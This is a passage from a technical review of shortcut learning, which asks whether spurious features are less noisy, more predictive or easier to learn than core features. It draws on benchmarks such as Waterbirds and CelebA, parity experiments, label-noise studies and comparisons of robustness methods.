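Hermann and colleagues' amplification works like the third case, since it enlarges the signal and the noise together. In their run with a ratio of 64, the noise-to-signal ratio was about 0.96 for the spurious feature and 0.78 for the core feature. The network still relied too much on the spurious feature, even though it was noisier by this measure. So while a low noise-to-signal ratio can produce a shortcut, shortcuts can also arise without one.

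Yang and colleagues built a method called Spare that relies on networks learning spurious features early in training. It trains a network for one or two passes on the standard benchmarks, clusters the examples in each class by the network's output, and then trains while sampling more often from the smaller clusters. Worst-group accuracy was 91.6% on Waterbirds and 90.3% on CelebA, compared with 62.6% and 47.7% for ordinary training. The method didn't use group labels for the training images, but the researchers used labelled validation groups to choose when to cluster.

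### How an easy spurious feature delays the core feature

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, studied what happens to the core feature in the meantime. Their inputs are strings of $+1$s and $-1$s, and each feature is a rule applied to its own part of the string. In the main example, each rule is a *parity*, the product of chosen entries. The spurious parity uses four entries and the core parity uses ten. The core parity always equals the label, and the spurious parity equals the label 90% of the time.

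Neither feature's value is noisy, but the longer parity is much harder to learn. Knowing nine of its ten entries reveals nothing about the product of all ten, so a network gets very little guidance until it combines them all. The researchers show that the first training signal for a parity shrinks exponentially with its length. For the spurious parity, the signal also includes the factor $2p-1$, which also appears in Fazla and Hashemi's formula.

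Once the network has learned the spurious feature, it learns the core feature more slowly. The reason follows from the logistic loss. The best predictor that uses only the spurious feature assigns its answer a probability of $p$. A majority example then pushes the network with a strength of $1-p$, and a minority example pushes with a strength of $p$. Weighting these by the sizes of the two groups gives

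$$p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p)$$

Without the spurious feature, the total push toward the core feature would be $\tfrac{1}{2}$. The spurious feature multiplies this by $4p(1-p)$, which is 0.36 at 90% agreement, 0.19 at 95% and 0.04 at 99%. A simpler spurious feature lengthens the delay because this reduction starts earlier.

The experiments broadly agreed. The network learned the core feature later when the spurious feature was simpler or the correlation was stronger, and even a spurious feature almost as complex as the core one had a noticeable effect. With an unlimited supply of new examples, the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly, even at 99% agreement. With the stacked digits and photographs, by contrast, the correlation was perfect and the networks never used the photographs. With limited data, the delay lowered accuracy, presumably because the network could memorize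 the exceptions before it learned the core feature.

The network stored the two features in mostly separate sets of units, and when agreement between the features was high, it kept the spurious units even after learning the core feature. Retraining the last layer on balanced data worked by reducing the weights on the spurious units. This is a more detailed account of why Kirichenko and colleagues' method succeeds on Waterbirds.

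### When the two phases overlap

Spare and Just Train Twice both need the network to learn the spurious feature well before the core feature. This works for the parities. Qiu and colleagues found a counterexample in *staircase* functions, which take the sign of a sum such as

$$x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3 + \dots$$

A network can learn the first term, then use it to learn the second, and so on. It therefore learns the easy parts of the core feature while still learning the spurious one. When the spurious feature is a staircase of seven terms and the core feature is a staircase of fourteen, the network gets some minority examples right and some majority examples wrong early in training.

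The researchers scored each method by comparing the minority examples it identified with the real ones, dividing the number of examples in both sets by the number in at least one. Scores stayed below 0.5 for both methods, and giving extra weight to the examples they identified did not improve worst-group accuracy. The methods also had trouble with a set of stacked images whose spurious and core features were both harder than usual.

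Qiu and colleagues argue that this weakness doesn't show up on the standard benchmarks because their spurious features are much simpler than their core features. Spare's high scores on Waterbirds and CelebA may depend on that difference. A developer who doesn't know how hard the two features are to learn in a new dataset would need at least some group labels to check whether the early outputs identify the minority.

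## Is the spurious feature less noisy in real datasets?

"Less noisy" can mean several things. Qiu and colleagues point out that some papers measure how easy a feature is by the variance of its noise, while others count the straight pieces in a decision boundary. At least three separate claims tend to run together:

- The spurious feature is *cleaner*. It shows the attribute with fewer errors than the core feature shows the label.
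- The attribute is *more predictive*. It matches the training label more often than a reading of the core feature does.
- The spurious feature is *easier to extract*. A network needs less training, fewer layers or smaller weights to use it.

Let $e_c$ be the error rate of the best reading of the label from the core feature, $e_s$ the error rate of the best reading of the attribute from the spurious feature, and $q$ the share of training examples in which attribute and label disagree. The spurious feature is cleaner if $e_s < e_c$, and the attribute is more predictive if $q < e_c$. A model that sees only the spurious feature gets the label wrong at a rate of

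$$q + e_s - 2q\,e_s$$

because it errs when either the attribute or its reading of the attribute is misleading, but not when both are.

The synthetic models show that the claims can come apart:

- **Cleaner only.** In the Gaussian model with a core variance of 25, the spurious numbers have a twenty-fifth of the noise, but the attribute is wrong about the label 10% of the time and the core feature only 2.3%.
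- **More predictive only.** With both variances at 100, the two features are equally clean, but the attribute matches the label 90% of the time and the core feature 84%.
- **Easier only.** In Shah and colleagues' slab data, networks chose a simple feature that was right at most 95% of the time over complicated ones that were always right.

### The real cases side by side

| Case | Does the core feature settle the label? | Strength of the correlation | Claims that plausibly hold | Main evidence |
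|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Nearly always | Background matches in 95% of images | Cleaner, easier | Networks settle on the background before the bird |
| CelebA | Usually, though labels are inconsistent | 94% of blond people are women | Unclear, but not more predictive | Gender alone gets 55% of labels right |
| Negation in MultiNLI | Yes, for a careful reader | "Never" multiplies the odds of contradiction by 2.86 | Cleaner, easier | A simple program can find the word without error |
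| Length in preference data | Only in part, since people's tastes differ | Longer answers are over-represented among those preferred | Cleaner, easier | Length can be counted exactly |
| BRAF and MSI | Perhaps not | The two often occur together | Possibly all three | Scores fall among patients with the same MSI status |
| Pneumonia and hospital | No, since diagnosis also needs symptoms | Pneumonia in 34.2% of X-rays at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at NIH | All three | A network identified the hospital over 99.9% of the time |
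| Pneumothorax and chest drain | Usually, but the sign can be faint | Drains in 80% of test cases | Cleaner, easier | AUC of 0.94 with a drain and 0.77 without |

The pneumonia study gives the best evidence that the spurious feature is less noisy. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave a higher AUC than the network reached within either hospital, where it had to rely on the lungs or on weaker cues. In MultiNLI, a negation word is a very reliable signal when it appears, but it is too rare to predict most labels. The BRAF evidence shows that the networks used correlated traits, but not which of the three advantages those traits had.

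### Two readings of Waterbirds and CelebA

*Freeze then Train* (Ye, Zou and Zhang, 2022) treats the bird in a Waterbirds image as a perfect predictor, because the species determines the label. It puts the core noise in Waterbirds at 0% and the spurious noise at 5%, the share of images whose background disagrees with the label. For CelebA, it puts the spurious noise at 42%. By this measure the spurious feature is the noisier one in both datasets, and ordinary training still does badly on the minority. But the measure compares the attribute with the label, so it shows how well the attribute predicts the label, not how clearly it appears in the image.

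The answer depends on the network as well as the data, though, because the network has to identify the bird from pixels. Some birds are small or half hidden, some labels are wrong, and the network's own features are imperfect. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on images with no correlation between bird and background, its worst-group error was still 8.1%. With plain grey backgrounds, it was still 4.5%. For that network, the bird was therefore about as good a predictor as the background, which is wrong 5% of the time. For the newer network that reached 97% after retraining, the bird was probably a better predictor than the background.

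Hair colour is noisy in practice too, but predicting from gender alone gets 45% of the labels wrong, and no plausible amount of noise would make hair colour a worse predictor than that.

*Understanding Domain Generalization* (Qiao and Low, 2024) offers a way to reconcile the two readings. It starts with a core feature that would determine every label, then flips some of the labels. An image that lacks crucial information can count as label noise, so this setup also covers imperfect core features. The two cases aren't fully equivalent, because a better network may recognise a half-hidden bird but can't correct a wrong label.

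### How to measure it

A direct test would go roughly like this:

1. Balance the four groups, so that a classifier for the bird gains nothing from the background, and the other way round.
2. Train one network to predict the label and an identical network to predict the attribute, on the same images.
3. Compare their errors on a balanced test set. These estimate $e_c$ and $e_s$. Then compare $e_c$ with $q$ in the original, unbalanced data.
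4. Repeat with different amounts of data and training. Extra training should shrink an error that comes from a feature being hard to extract, but noise leaves a floor.
5. Add noise to one feature at a time, retrain on the unbalanced data, and measure worst-group accuracy.

The balanced Waterbirds training set has only 224 images, too few for a good estimate, but the dataset's scripts can generate more.

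Few published studies report both errors. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) reports them for a dataset of animals and plants photographed in Asia and Europe. Bell and colleagues built the dataset with exactly the group sizes of Waterbirds, so the type of organism correlates with the continent. They fitted two linear classifiers to the features of a pretrained network, one to predict the continent and one to tell animals from plants. The continent classifier did no better than chance, while the other did much better. In this dataset, the spurious feature was therefore neither less noisy nor easier to predict than the type of organism, at least for a linear classifier.

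To see how much such a correlation matters, they train one network in the ordinary way and another with reweighting, and compare the probabilities that the two assign to the correct labels in the worst test group:

$$K = \log \frac{P(\text{correct labels} \mid \text{reweighted network})}{P(\text{correct labels} \mid \text{ordinary network})}$$

$K$ was 0.22 for animals and plants, compared with 1.32 for Waterbirds. Since the group sizes were the same, the strength of the correlation can't explain the difference. (The two tasks may differ in other ways, such as how hard the label is to learn.)

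Bell and colleagues also ran the noise test on Waterbirds. Adding noise to the backgrounds lowered $K$, and adding it to the birds raised $K$. Plain grey backgrounds gave much the same result as fully noisy ones, which makes it less likely that the network was simply memorizing the noise. The link between the recorded labels and backgrounds never changed, so a statistic computed from those records alone would not have shown the effect.

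All three claims predict this result, because noise makes a lake a less clean sign of water, makes it harder to extract, and reduces how well its pixels predict the label. A more informative experiment would measure $e_s$ and $e_c$ at each noise level and check whether the network's preference switches where the two are equal.

*Salient ImageNet* (2021) describes a similar test that doesn't require retraining. The test adds noise to the spurious regions of real photographs to measure *core accuracy*, and to the core regions to measure *spurious accuracy*. These accuracies reflect what a trained network uses, not how well it could have detected either feature. They also depend on the strength of the noise and on finding every spurious region, and the paper acknowledges that its method may miss some.

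### A direct test of difficulty

*Beyond Distribution Shift* (Murali, Puli and colleagues, 2023) uses *prediction depth* to measure how easy a feature is for a given network. At each layer, the method classifies an image by comparing its internal features with those of training images. The prediction depth is the earliest layer after which the classification no longer changes, so a low depth means an easy image.

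They then stacked pairs of pictures, with the spurious picture above the core one. In training, the spurious picture always matched the label. For the test, they blanked out the spurious picture and measured how well a ResNet-18 classified the core picture alone.

| Core picture (mean depth) | Spurious picture (mean depth) | Accuracy from the core picture |
|---|---|---|
| Coats and dresses (3.9) | Planes and cars (6.8) | 98.95% |
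| Coats and dresses (3.9) | Digits (2.2) | 50.75% |
| Japanese characters (5) | Planes and cars (6.8) | 98.30% |
| Japanese characters (5) | Digits (2.2) | 50.48% |
| Digits (2.2) | Planes and cars (6.8) | 99.5% |
| Digits (2.2) | Characters, one class with a white patch (1.1) | 68.78% |

The network learned the core picture whenever it was easier than the spurious one. When the spurious picture was easier, accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing, except in the last row, where the four runs varied widely. The spurious attribute agreed with the label in every training example, so perfect agreement with the label isn't enough to make a network use an attribute.

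The experiment is less informative about noise, because the easier image was usually also the less noisy one. A photograph of a plane is harder to learn than a digit, and networks also classify it less reliably. Repeating the experiment with deliberately blurred or mislabelled digits would help separate the effects of difficulty and noise.

How easy a feature is to learn also varies between networks, so no general ranking of features will hold for all of them. Murali and colleagues describe a task in which a white patch sits in one corner of images of even digits and in the opposite corner of images of odd ones. An ordinary fully connected network can use the patch, but a network that ignores position can't.

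### Wrong labels and spurious correlations together

Adding wrong labels makes the core feature a worse predictor without altering the images. Jo and colleagues note that a quarter of the labels in Coloured MNIST, a benchmark of red and green digits, are wrong by design, so the digit's shape predicts the recorded label only 75% of the time. In the version that Qiao and Low describe, colour agrees with the label about 85% of the time, which makes it more predictive than shape. An ordinary network got only 3.4% of the worst group right in Jo and colleagues' experiments. Qiao and Low found that ordinary training did about as well as specialized methods when the labels were clean, but deteriorated much faster than most of them as noise was added.

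Several teams have added wrong labels to Waterbirds and CelebA. The table shows worst-group accuracy on clean test labels.

| Study and method | Waterbirds, no added noise | Waterbirds, 10% wrong | CelebA, no added noise | CelebA, 10% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qiao and Low, ordinary training | 81.5% | 64.6% | 71.7% | 65.4% |
| Jo and colleagues, group DRO | 90.6% | 72.9% | 89.3% | 66.9% |
| Jo and colleagues, POTER | 90.9% | 89.4% | 90.4% | 87.6% |
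| Ye and colleagues, ordinary training and last-layer retraining | 95.0% | 87.6% | 95.0% | 92.4% |
| Ye and colleagues, Freeze then Train | 94.5% | 92.4% | 95.3% | 93.1% |

Ye and colleagues divide the images into two groups by attribute alone and remove some images from CelebA to strengthen its correlation, so their figures aren't comparable with the rest.

Randomly flipping 10% of the labels shouldn't change the best answer for any image, since the true label is still the most likely one. Large drops like the 17 points in the first row must therefore come from how the networks learn. The most obvious cause is that they memorize wrong labels, though Qiao and Low saw less of this on Waterbirds than their theory predicted. They suggest that pretrained networks need so few training steps that they don't memorize much. Methods built to find features that hold across different environments were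 robust to the noise on Coloured MNIST, but had no consistent advantage on Waterbirds or CelebA.

POTER, Jo and colleagues' own method, gives more weight to training images that resemble minority examples of the same label from a clean validation set, rather than using the network's errors to choose which images to emphasize. A landbird mislabelled "waterbird" looks unlike the real waterbirds on land, so it gets little weight. That probably explains much of POTER's resilience, but the clean validation set also gives the method correct labels for the examples that matter most.

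Ye and colleagues come closest to testing a threshold. For a linear network with unlimited data, they show that the best fit to the training data gives the core feature a share of

$$\alpha = \frac{\eta_{\text{spu}}^2}{\eta_{\text{core}}^2 + \eta_{\text{spu}}^2}$$

where $\eta_{\text{core}}$ and $\eta_{\text{spu}}$ measure the noise in the two features. If the core feature is twice as noisy, its share is only 0.2. Retraining the last layer can scale this up, but it scales up the noise from the spurious feature too.

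One study compared a network's features before and after ordinary training on Waterbirds, retraining the last layer in both cases. With no added noise, ordinary training improved worst-group accuracy by 1.8 points. At 10% noise it lowered accuracy by 5.5 points, and it was already harmful at 6%, just above the 5% rate at which the background disagrees with the label. The proposed remedy is to keep some pretrained features that no label has influenced and train the rest.

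This looks like good support for the predictiveness claim, but how they chose which labels to flip complicates it. To keep the background mismatched with the label in 5% of images, they took half of the flips from the minority, which makes up only 5% of the images. At 5% noise, half of the minority labels are wrong, and at 10% nearly all are. The crossover comes just where most minority labels start to match the background, so a shortage of correctly labelled minority images could produce it even if the relative noise of the two features played no role.

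In Jo and colleagues' experiments with noise confined to the minority, an earlier method that corrects labels using similar images fell from 88.1% to 7.5% on Waterbirds as the share of wrong minority labels rose from 10% to 60%. POTER still reached 78.3% at the highest rate. Jo and colleagues call the combination of label noise and spurious correlations "largely underexplored", and studies that vary both noise rates independently on real photographs would be especially useful.

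### What the answer would change

If the spurious attribute is more predictive than the core feature, the predictor with the best average accuracy relies on it, so adding photographs in the same proportions won't fix the model's failures on the minority group. A developer has to change the objective or the group proportions, or get better information about the core feature, such as sharper images.

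If a large network relies on the spurious feature because it is less noisy and so leaves fewer points to memorize, reweighting should fail without strong regularization and subsampling should work. The CelebA results fit this explanation. More data doesn't help in this case either, because the number of exceptions to both features grows in proportion to the dataset.

If the spurious feature is only easier to learn, not less noisy, there is more reason for optimism. Whitening or margin control may remove its advantage, and with enough examples the network may learn the core feature anyway, as Qiu and colleagues' networks did with unlimited data.

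Qiao and Low's theory shows why more data could help in this case. Let the attribute agree with the true label in a share $\gamma$ of $n$ examples, and flip a share $\eta$ of the labels at random. A classifier that uses only the core feature has to memorize the $\eta n$ flipped examples. A classifier that uses only the spurious feature has to memorize

$$n\big[\gamma\eta + (1-\gamma)(1-\eta)\big]$$

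examples, which is $n(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta)$ more. Memorizing lengthens the weights, and training favours short ones, so the spurious classifier wins only if it saves enough elsewhere. With $C$ as the average cost of memorizing a point, the condition is

$$\lVert w_{\text{core}}\rVert^2 - \lVert w_{\text{spu}}\rVert^2 \ge n(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta)\,C$$

where the left side is the extra length needed to use the core feature itself. With 1,000 examples and 99% agreement, the spurious classifier has to memorize ten more points when the labels are clean, but only five more when a quarter are wrong. Label noise thus removes part of the core feature's advantage, and more data restores it.

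Their simulations agreed. With clean labels and 99% agreement, an overparameterized classifier did almost perfectly on the minority. Adding noise raised minority error much more than majority error, and adding data brought both down. The theory doesn't assume a cleaner spurious feature, but it does assume that the core feature needs larger weights, which is a version of the claim that it is harder to extract. (Geometric skew is a reason for caution, because it makes the core feature more expensive as the dataset grows.)

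A developer could test this with little compute by training on a tenth, a third and all of CelebA, keeping the group proportions fixed. If worst-group accuracy rose steadily with more data, that would favour the explanation that the spurious feature is easier to learn. A plateau well below average accuracy would point to noise, provided that the network was large enough and had trained for long enough.

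The remedy may also depend on how much easier the spurious feature is to learn than the core feature. In *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023) made two versions of a dataset. Networks learn the spurious feature quickly in one version. In the other, the spurious feature is more varied and they learn it slowly, though still before the core feature. Ordinary training failed on both, with worst-group accuracies of 21.9% and 29.3%. Just Train Twice, which uses early mistakes to identify the minority, scored 63.5% on the fast version but 55.8% on the slow one, and Spare also did worse on the slow version. Balancing the known groups did better on the slow version, at 69.9% compared with 64.4% on the fast one. One other method that infers the groups held up, so the slow feature is a problem for only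 some of these methods.

### Benchmarks that disagree about the best method

If all these failures had a single cause, a method that addressed it should do well on every benchmark. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, tested 20 methods on 12 datasets and found that methods improved results for some kinds of imbalance but not others. When Bell and colleagues compared the published rankings, last-layer retraining came first on Waterbirds but second to last on NICO++, a collection of photographs of everyday objects, animals and plants in settings such as grass, rock and water. Across all methods, scores on the two benchmarks were negatively correlated. The rankings also depend on the experiment. In Bell and colleagues' own results, a method that mixes training examples from different groups came first on Waterbirds.

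The contrast with NICO++ is weaker evidence against a single cause than it seems. Yang and colleagues don't classify NICO++ as having a spurious correlation. It has 60 categories and six settings, and some combinations have no training images, so a method that rebalances the data to counter a shortcut has no images to use in those groups. The $K$ of −0.47 for NICO++ is consistent with this, since it means that reweighting made the worst group's correct labels *less* probable.

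Waterbirds and CelebA make a fairer comparison, since both have a spurious correlation and unequal classes. The rankings of methods on the two datasets agreed only mildly. This suggests that a method that helps when the spurious feature is the background may not help when it is gender, though differences in tuning and in the size of the smallest group could also change the rankings.

CelebA also fits poorly with explanations based on how easy a feature is to learn. Qiao and Low suggest that gender may be *harder* to learn than hair colour, which would make the correlation less harmful. But CelebA had the highest $K$ of all the benchmarks, at 2.39. Both can be true, because reweighting also makes up for the overall shortage of blond people, and $K$ doesn't separate that benefit from the benefit of removing a shortcut.

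Bell and colleagues recommend choosing a method by its results on the benchmark with the most similar $K$. This beat the choices based on average scores in four of eight tests, by about a point or less, and tied in one. $K$ combines the strength of the correlation with the difficulty of both features, so two datasets can have the same $K$ for different reasons. Measuring $e_c$, $e_s$ and $q$ separately would give a developer a better idea of which benchmark resembles their problem.
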